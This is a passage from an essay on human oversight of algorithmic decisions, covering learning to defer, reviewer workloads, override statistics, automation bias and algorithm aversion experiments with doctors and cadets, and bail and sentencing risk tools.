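But a person may be even worse than the model at the cases where the model does badly. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, a form of skin cancer, working with a doctor who is worse at it. An older approach, called rejection learning, sets a fixed penalty for every case the model passes to a person, so the model passes on a case whenever its own chance of error exceeds that penalty. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed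 penalty with the expected error of the person who would receive the case, and called this approach learning to defer.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the ideal rule when all errors are equally costly. The system should pass a case to the person when

P(person is right about this case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right)

If the model's confidence in its answer is only 60% but the doctor is right in half of such cases, the case stays with the model. The case goes to the doctor even when the model's confidence is 85% if the doctor is right in 95% of such cases.

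The rule needs an estimate of the person's accuracy, which varies over a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy women's scans that they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If a model correctly cleared 77% of such scans, the rule would send them to a radiologist at eight o'clock and leave them to the model at eleven.

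Their own system uses a record of the person's recent successes and failures to adjust which cases it passes to that person. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer, although the experts were simulated. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tracks how much work the person has already done and keeps that person's share of the cases between a lower and an upper limit.

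A system like Mou's can learn how accurate a person is only from the cases it passes to her, and only if somebody later checks her answers. A bank can't check its officers' refusals, so its record of their performance would be incomplete.

Learning to defer can give a reviewer more time for each case she receives, but she never sees the cases the model handles. An applicant might go without a human reader because the system has estimated that loan officers do badly with people like her. Madras and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the people are biased against a group and the model is less so. That seems right but incomplete, because whoever trains the sorting step also decides who gets a person's judgement at all.

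### Ninety seconds a case

A reviewer with 300 cases in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks and every file opens instantly. If 20 of the cases need 15 minutes each, the other 280 get about 32 seconds apiece. Giving every case ten minutes would take seven reviewers, so a manager who hires only one has already decided that most cases will be reviewed very briefly.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check a language model's marking of 82 exam answers, which is just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake this model tended to make, or concentrating on borderline marks.

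Selective checking is a sensible use of 20 minutes, but nobody judges the answers that the checker skips. A checker who looks only at scores near the threshold will miss mistakes with scores far from it, such as the low risk that the pneumonia model gave to patients with asthma.

A reviewer who reads quickly may still be exercising judgement. An experienced radiologist may need only 16 seconds to see that a scan is clear. The radiologists in the German study spent a median of 99 seconds on alert-category scans, so they evidently slowed down when something called for it. If reviewers take the same few seconds over every case, even when the file contradicts the model, it is much harder to believe that they are reading.

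### Testing what moves the outcome

An organisation can test how much its reviewers rely on the score and how much on the file. It takes closed or invented cases, changes the score while keeping the file the same, and counts how often the decision changes. Then it repeats the test, changing the file and keeping the score the same.

Suppose a bank prepares two versions of each of 100 loan files and assigns them at random to different officers, so that nobody sees the same applicant twice. It gets these results:

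| Difference between the two versions | Decisions that differ |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5 of 100 |
| Score of 0.15 or 0.30, same file | 40 of 100 |
| Missed payments confirmed or shown to be a clerical error, same score | 8 of 100 |

Officers disagree about five files in 100 even when nothing has changed. By comparison, changing the score affected about 35 decisions and changing the facts about three, so these officers are mostly passing the model's output along. Some response to the score is reasonable, since it may summarise information an officer could not weigh in her head. But evidence that the missed payments never happened should matter a good deal, particularly when the score still reflects them.

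The result depends on the size of the changes. A bank that wanted to make its officers look good could compare a tiny change in the score with a large change in the file, so it would be better if someone outside the bank chose the cases.

### Counting overrides

Existing records are cheaper to use than an experiment, but easier to misread. An override is a person's final decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 50. She corrects 20 errors and spoils 30 right answers:

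| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer agrees | 870 | 80 | 950 |
| Reviewer overrides | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is 95%. The final decisions contain 110 errors, 80 that she left alone and 30 that she introduced, so her review made the results slightly worse. In a yes-or-no case, an override turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. She therefore reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are correct, and only 40% of them were.

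She may still have been useful if some errors cost more than others. The bank's threshold of 0.20 implies that a default costs four times as much as a lost customer. If her 20 corrections all prevented defaults and her 30 mistakes all turned away good customers, she saved the bank the equivalent of 80 lost customers and cost it 30. If her corrections all approved good customers and her mistakes all approved people who defaulted, she did far more damage than the error count suggests.

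A 95% agreement rate between a reviewer and a model doesn't show whether the reviewer read the files. She might have approved nearly all of the model's answers without reading the files, or she might have studied each case and usually reached the same answer on her own. If a model and a reviewer are each right 97% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or about 94%, of yes-or-no cases without either influencing the other.

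Knowing the model's error rate helps a little in interpreting how often a reviewer agrees with it. If the model made 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer would have agreed 900 times, so one who agreed 950 times must have let at least 50 errors through. Those missed errors aren't evidence of carelessness, because a forged payslip could have misled both her and the model.

The organisation can distinguish between the two explanations by planting errors. It adds, say, 40 cases in which the recommendation presented as the model's is wrong and the file plainly contradicts it. A reviewer who reads the files will object to most of these recommendations, while one who signs without reading will object to very few. The organisation should also check how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations, since someone who rejected every recommendation would catch all 40 errors.

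Whoever runs the test has to withdraw the planted cases before they affect anyone, and the cases shouldn't be much more obvious than the model's real mistakes. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, which makes the measurement somewhat less accurate but benefits the applicants. The benefit may also last, since Sterz and colleagues note that training people on a system's errors can help them recognise such errors later.

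### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer who misses most of the planted errors may be careless, or her job may make careful work impossible. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective only if the person meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* She can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an override box whose contents nobody reads.
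- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about the case, the system and her own options to see when to act and how.
- *Self-control.* She can choose a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions, and overrides the model whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly, may meet the other three conditions perfectly.

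On their account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and an employer influences most of them. Time pressure reduces epistemic access, and a target like naviHealth's for length of stay gives staff a reason to want something other than the right answer. Holding reviewers accountable can also make oversight less effective. If a reviewer has to write a report each time she overrides the model but not when she agrees, she may let through some recommendations she thinks are wrong.

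Some evidence suggests that people notice when these conditions are missing. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These are self-reports, though, and an overseer can feel blameless even when she could have prevented the harm.

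Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The reviewer who raised the number of errors from 100 to 110 would probably fail this test, although she may have had authority, a clear head and good intentions. Sterz and colleagues could answer that she must have lacked sufficient epistemic access. That answer is reasonable, but it means an organisation may not know whether its reviewers meet the four conditions until it has counted their mistakes.

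### Where the judgement sits

The traditional view is that judgement stays with the person who signs. UnitedHealth's defence depends on this view, since the company says that only doctors refuse coverage. It gives the patient a named person to question, and the doctor can't blame a computer for a decision she was free to refuse. But the view is sound only to the extent that she really is free to refuse. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it. When someone signs after 32 seconds with a file, the signature may show little more than who will take the blame.

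Others place the real decision earlier, with the people who design and configure the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that choices of targets, categories and thresholds shape what a decision is about before anyone makes it. When a hospital uses predicted cost to measure need, its doctors are already answering a question about cost rather than need. Ji also criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional using the system, when the person affected by the decision most needs room to question it.

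This view fits the 260 hospital patients for whom a call from a nurse depended on the choice of threshold. But whoever chose the threshold never saw their files, so that person set a policy and can't have weighed the particulars of any case. If the nurses then follow the threshold automatically, nobody has exercised judgement about those patients, and it would be misleading to say that the judgement moved to the person who chose the threshold.

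A third group of writers doubts that such a decision has a single author. Amoore, in *Doubtful Algorithms*, interviewed people who design neural networks for border control. One said that he "plays with" his models. He takes them to the uniformed border team in the next building and adjusts them as he compares their risk scores with the scores he is aiming for. Amoore argues that no identifiable person then decides, for example, how many false alarms to accept for each missed threat. Designers, officers, training data and the model's calculations together produce the answer. She calls the human in the loop "an impossible figure" because the final score conceals countless uncertainties that no one at a screen could engage with.

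Aradau and Blanke (2022), in *Algorithmic Reason*, reach a similar conclusion from how predictive policing software works. They draw on the philosopher Günther Anders, who corresponded with Claude Eatherly, a pilot involved in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders thought it inaccurate to say that the man who pressed the button had "acted", since pressing it took almost no effort and he never saw what the bomb did to people. Anders considered this typical of modern work, in which each person contributes a small step and can't picture the result.

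Aradau and Blanke find the same dispersal within some models. A random forest, for example, builds thousands of small decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their answers. When a court uses a random forest to predict whether a defendant is safe to release on bail, no single tree determines the prediction.

These writers describe well how such systems are made, and they explain why looking for a single person who made the decision so often fails. But Amoore's claim about the human in the loop seems too strong. A border officer can notice that the system has confused a traveller with someone of the same name without engaging with millions of parameters.

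People can still be responsible for a shared decision. According to Sterz and colleagues, a reviewer and the organisation that employs her can both be responsible for the same risk if both knew about it and could have acted. Robodebt involved many people, but the Royal Commission could still trace important choices behind it. A border agency could likewise record who approved the final setting and what rate of false alarms they knew it would produce, even if the setting was reached through months of adjustment.

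## How people weigh a machine's recommendation

A loan officer with a complete file, enough time and the authority to overrule a model may still give the model's score too much or too little weight. Researchers study this in experiments where they know the right answers and control the advice.

### Weight of advice

If a person gives a numerical estimate both before and after she sees the advice, researchers can calculate how far it moved her:

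weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer reads an application and puts the chance of default at 35%. The model's score is 0.23, and after seeing it she settles on 29%. Her weight of advice is (0.29 − 0.35) / (0.23 − 0.35) = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the model's score. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

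The formula needs an initial estimate, so it can't be used when the person sees the advice first. It also doesn't show whether the advice changed a yes-or-no decision. With the bank's threshold at 0.25, this officer would refuse the applicant both before and after seeing the score, even though the score changed her estimate a lot. For yes-or-no answers, researchers usually count how often people switch to the recommended answer, or compare people who got good advice with people who got bad advice.

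How much weight the advice deserves depends on who is more accurate. If the officer and the model both make errors that are unrelated and don't lean in either direction, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

best weight = (officer's typical error)² / [(officer's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²]

The best weight to give the model's recommendation is 0.5 if the person and the model are equally accurate, but 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, if the person's errors are typically twice as large as the model's.

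This weight is best only on average, and the officer should give much less weight to a score that the file contradicts. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when following it would give better results. The same officer can make both mistakes, so telling her to trust the model more will reduce her aversion but increase her automation bias. To reduce both, she has to get better at telling good advice from bad.

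### What makes people follow or reject advice

A machine's recommendation makes it easy to skip the effort of checking. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they have. A heavy workload should make this worse, because a busy reviewer has less time to check.

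People also tend to stop checking a machine that has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 40 answers and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one. A more accurate model may still lead to fewer mistakes overall, because it makes fewer errors for people to miss.

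*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up this kind of trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
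| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table also shows that all three groups sometimes rejected good advice, since they gave a wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was correct. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong unusually often.

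People reject good advice partly because they are attached to their own first impression. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors often dismiss accurate suggestions that contradict what they already think, and accept wrong ones that agree with it. If so, both mistakes may come from doctors trusting their own judgement.

### Do people and models do better together?

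If people could tell good advice from bad, a person with a model should do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) looked for this advantage in 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguished *augmentation*, where the combination beats the person alone, from *synergy*, where it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, they found augmentation but no synergy.

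The same group has since published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an updated review that also covers generative AI. Both reviews express results as g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
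| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The apparent fall from −0.23 to −0.35 may be due to chance, since the newer estimate's 95% confidence interval, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the older figure. The newer estimate also comes from only 171 of the update's comparisons, while the result for augmentation comes from 1,955. Results varied widely between experiments, and more than 90% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. A bank or hospital therefore can't assume the average applies to its own staff and model.

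According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a perspective article in JAMA in August 2026 interpreted such evidence more bluntly, arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI working together. This would follow if people couldn't tell which of the machine's answers were wrong, since most of their changes would then replace right answers with wrong ones.

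Two trials of medical diagnosis suggest that how well doctors diagnose with a model's help depends partly on how they use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. These doctors did not score significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, whose median score was 74%. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

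In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, showed its diagnoses beside the doctor's, and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors with conventional resources averaged 75%. Those who saw the model's analysis before giving their own averaged 85%, and those who saw it afterwards averaged 82%. The model alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group that saw its analysis.

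The doctors in the earlier trial may have rejected good suggestions, but Goh and colleagues thought they might also have lacked the skill to write good prompts. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their trial to the customised system. That is plausible because the model alone did about equally well in both trials, but the comparison is between two separate groups of doctors.

### When the advice is wrong

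Qazi and colleagues tested how a language model's errors affect doctors who have been taught about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their trial, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

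Doctors who received error-free ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with errors in half their cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect performance on the other cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include doctors who never looked at the advice.

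Wrong information from any source could lower a doctor's score, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so it can't show that doctors defer more to machines than to people. It also had no group working without advice. The 14 points are therefore the difference between scores with good and bad advice, and the harm from bad advice could be smaller when compared with having no model.

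*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier experiment that supports the objection. The researchers showed chest X-rays to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine, along with advice that was either correct or wrong and was labelled as coming from either an AI or a fellow radiologist. Wrong advice misled doctors whichever label it had, and it misled the non-radiologists more.

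But the researchers point out that a doctor usually looks at the case herself before asking a colleague, and then discusses it with them. An automated system may be harder to question. A model can also repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it, affecting far more patients than a mistaken colleague would. The trial by Qazi and colleagues is good evidence that wrong advice from a language model can harm the reasoning of doctors with AI training, even if the same advice from a person would have done equal harm.

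### When the error is hard to see

A doctor can correct a machine only if she can see evidence that it is wrong. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on AI governance, reports on an experiment that tested whether doctors notice when a system gets worse, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 doctors an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, and lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

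The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had become worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. The task tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so completely.

Neely stresses that the doctors did not reliably override the AI in the last block. But the AI was wrong every time in that block, and the doctors were right 58% of the time, so they must have rejected its answer in more than half of the cases. Many were apparently correcting individual answers without concluding that the system had failed. A doctor who only corrects the errors she notices has no reason to report a fault or switch the system off.

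Reliability is also hard to judge from a few cases. In ten cases, a system that is right 90% of the time makes one error on average, and one that is right 60% of the time makes four. A doctor could notice the difference only if she found out which answers were wrong. According to Neely, the researchers recommend that the organisation do the monitoring, since it can look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

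Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to imagine treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The doctors chose whether to treat each patient and then learned whether that patient had recovered.

The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues measured effectiveness as the difference between these two rates, so the correct rating was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The doctors rated the drug at 69.5 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

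A second experiment, with 118 doctors, used a drug that did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct rating was 0. The doctors rated it at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

The label influenced which patients the doctors treated, and those choices made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients. On average, that left only about three of the 30 untreated, which made it hard to learn how many people recover without the drug. They treated only 56% of the "less sensitive" group, which left about 13 untreated patients for comparison, and their rating of 51 for that group was almost exactly right.

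The trade publication Digital Health Insights called this "professional laziness" in *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), which seems unfair. A doctor who has heard that a drug helps certain patients has a good reason to give it to them, and does not normally withhold treatment to create a comparison group. Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors may have been sensibly deferring to a classification of a disease they knew nothing about, but add that the doctors should still have based their final ratings on the recoveries they saw. This criticism is strongest for the second experiment, where doctors left more patients untreated and could have noticed that most of those patients recovered.

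The result also does not depend on enthusiasm for AI. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how they treated patients. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, even though it did not describe the classification as AI-based. People may find it hard to unlearn a label once they have acted on it.

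### Algorithm aversion

Rejecting a machine's answer can also be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own.

Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both mistakes in their own experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries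 and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

| Share of the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These rounds include both right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for factors such as age and knowledge of AI.

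Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets may also have taken a military exercise more seriously than the public took a survey.

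Kahn and colleagues conclude from the second row of the table that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The figures probably exaggerate how common aversion was, because the paper counts people as following advice only if they switch to it. Each cadet had five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice across all cadets. The comparison uses 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept her answer would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

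So the experiment is more informative about automation bias than about aversion. It also suggests that reducing one mistake through training may not reduce the other. People seem most likely to show aversion when the machine contradicts a view they already hold with confidence. They seem most prone to automation bias when they are inexperienced, the machine has usually been right, or they have little else to go on.

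### Do the remedies work?

Researchers have often tried to improve decisions by adding an explanation to the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes the hope that explanations will let doctors check the reasons a diagnosis seems likely. The result from Everett and colleagues is encouraging, because their system explained its reasoning and criticised the doctor's. But nobody in the trial received the same diagnoses without this commentary, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

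Explanations do not always help people judge a machine's recommendation. *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, by the software company Dovetail, describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately biased a diagnostic AI and asked hundreds of clinicians to use it to diagnose the cause of patients' acute breathing problems. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 points even though the AI explained its answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or demand too much effort, especially among people who know little about AI.

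An explanation helps if it reveals something the person can check. If the bank's software lists two missed payments as the reason for an applicant's low score, and the file shows that she paid on time, the loan officer can see the mistake. A fluent paragraph about her "overall risk profile" gives the officer nothing to compare with the file, and may make a wrong score more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

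Another common remedy is to state how much confidence the advice deserves. In the West Point experiment, some recommendations came with a statement that their source had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others with a statement that it was still being tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the source described as well tested, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the source described as well tested was no more reliable. The cadets responded to a claim about testing, which is sensible only when the claim is true. A general claim also can't show which answers are wrong, so an officer who knows that a model is right 95% of the time still has to find its errors.

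A third remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can rely on the advice, most simply by requiring them to give their own answer first. The idea had good support. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who saw an AI's output first anchored on it. Kahn and colleagues report that a review by Romeo and Conti found the most effective designs prompt people to engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves.

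Two trials from 2026 are less encouraging about having doctors answer before they see the model's analysis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the three-point difference in overall scores between doctors who answered first and those who saw the analysis first could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who answered first scored 8.9 points lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Neely reports that in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, doctors who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's output first.

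Part of the explanation in the diagnosis trial may be that the model anchored on the doctor's answer, which it could read before producing its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the model went first. A developer could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer. Anchoring would not explain the heart-sound result, which comes from only 48 doctors split between two groups and needs repeating.

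Asking for a person's view first can still be useful, despite these trials. The German breast-screening alerts came only after a radiologist had recorded an opinion, and they still helped to find cancers. An organisation also needs its staff's initial answers to calculate the weight of advice.

Training may also help. Vinas told Digital Health Insights that teaching people critical thinking has reduced the illusion that a useless treatment works. But the doctors misled by ChatGPT in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI training, so a course of that kind isn't enough to prevent automation bias. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it's unclear whether the training reduced the bias.

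## What happened to judgement in courts, welfare offices and hospitals

Most of the people in these experiments worked on invented cases, so their mistakes harmed nobody. Judges, welfare staff and hospital doctors use models to make decisions about real people, and researchers who study these decisions usually can't plant errors or look up the right answers. Much of the evidence from courts and welfare offices is also about small scoring tools that predate today's language models.

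### Outcomes that nobody can observe

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. The models that produce these scores are mostly simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, uses nine factors about a person's age and criminal history. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that the PSA's weights seem to come from a logistic regression, the same type of model as our bank's, and were rounded to make them easier to add up.

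These tools predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. Its results imply that if a researcher picked one person who went on to reoffend and one who did not, the reoffender would have the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Finding out whether a tool predicts better than a judge is harder, because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label.

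Suppose a judge sees 100 people, releases 70 and jails 30. Police later arrest 14 of the 70. A model would also have released 70, but it would have swapped ten people the judge released for ten she jailed:

| | People | Arrested again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and model would both release | 60 | 9 |
| Only the judge would release | 10 | 5 |
| Only the model would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Judge and model would both jail | 20 | Unknown |

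The judge's releases led to 14 arrests. The model's would have led to nine, plus however many of the ten people in the third row would have reoffended. The model's total would be 11 if two of them reoffended, which is better than the judge's, and 17 if eight did, which is worse.

The judge may have jailed these ten because of something missing from the model's data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case they would be more dangerous than their scores suggest, and a researcher would be wrong to assume that they would have behaved like released people with the same scores.

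Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which helps researchers estimate how many jailed people would have reoffended if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 out of 100 people and police arrest about 14 of them, while a more lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 comparable people and police arrest 22. The 20 additional releases account for about eight arrests, so the reoffending rate is about 40% among people whom only the strict judge would have jailed. This comparison provides no data on the ten people whom even the lenient judge keeps in jail, so researchers have to try different assumptions about them.

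Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in 2018 to compare bail judges with a machine-learning model. The judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at almost the same rate as people with a 48% risk. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated by simulation that letting the model make the decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Studies of courts that introduced scores but left the decisions to judges have found much smaller effects.

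### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges received a recommendation based on the score and could ignore it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response.

Doleac (2019) presented an earlier version of the study that measured this response at the cut-off for "low risk". Offenders who scored just above the cut-off were six to seven percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it. The two groups are nearly identical, so a gap of this size is good evidence that the classification itself influenced judges.

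Even so, Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and did so systematically. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black offenders tended to receive longer ones. In a simulation, following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration, but slightly increased reoffending.

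Some of these departures may have been sound judgement. A judge can accept that a young offender is likely to offend again and still think he deserves a shorter sentence, because punishment has purposes other than preventing the next crime. Harsher departures for Black offenders are much harder to defend, and they show that giving a person the final say can introduce a bias as well as remove one. The tool's influence declined over time, so judges were not simply growing used to following it.

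### When bail judges override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied whether 62 bail judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. They used random assignment of cases to deal with selective labels. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* circulated as a working paper in 2023 and has since appeared in the Review of Economic Studies.

In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges would have done about as well by picking at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

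Angelova and colleagues looked for what distinguished the better judges, using information in the case reports that the algorithm did not have. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups weighed the details of the case, but the better judges chose more useful details. Only about six of the 62 judges (ten per cent) were in the better group, so this explanation needs testing elsewhere.

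A court could respond by restricting overrides, but that would also restrict the judges who use them well. It might do better to tell each judge how her past overrides turned out. Otherwise she would hear about the people she released who were arrested again, but never about the people she jailed who would have caused no trouble.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The most direct evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of the PSA. For two and a half years, until the end of 2019, the court official who dealt with newly arrested people saw the PSA in a random half of cases. The official chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and a "signature bond", which requires only a signed promise to return to court.

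Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published their analysis in PNAS in September 2025. It covers 1,891 first arrests. The counts in an earlier version of the paper give these rates:

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
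| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who had not seen the PSA's recommendation made decisions that matched it in about 70% of cases. Showing it to them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to about three-quarters of cases, so most of that agreement can't be attributed to the PSA. Showing it also left the total amount of cash bail almost unchanged but changed who had to pay it.

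Random assignment makes it possible to tell whether this change reduced errors, even though the total number of errors remains unknown. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, arrested again | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 600 | 600 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

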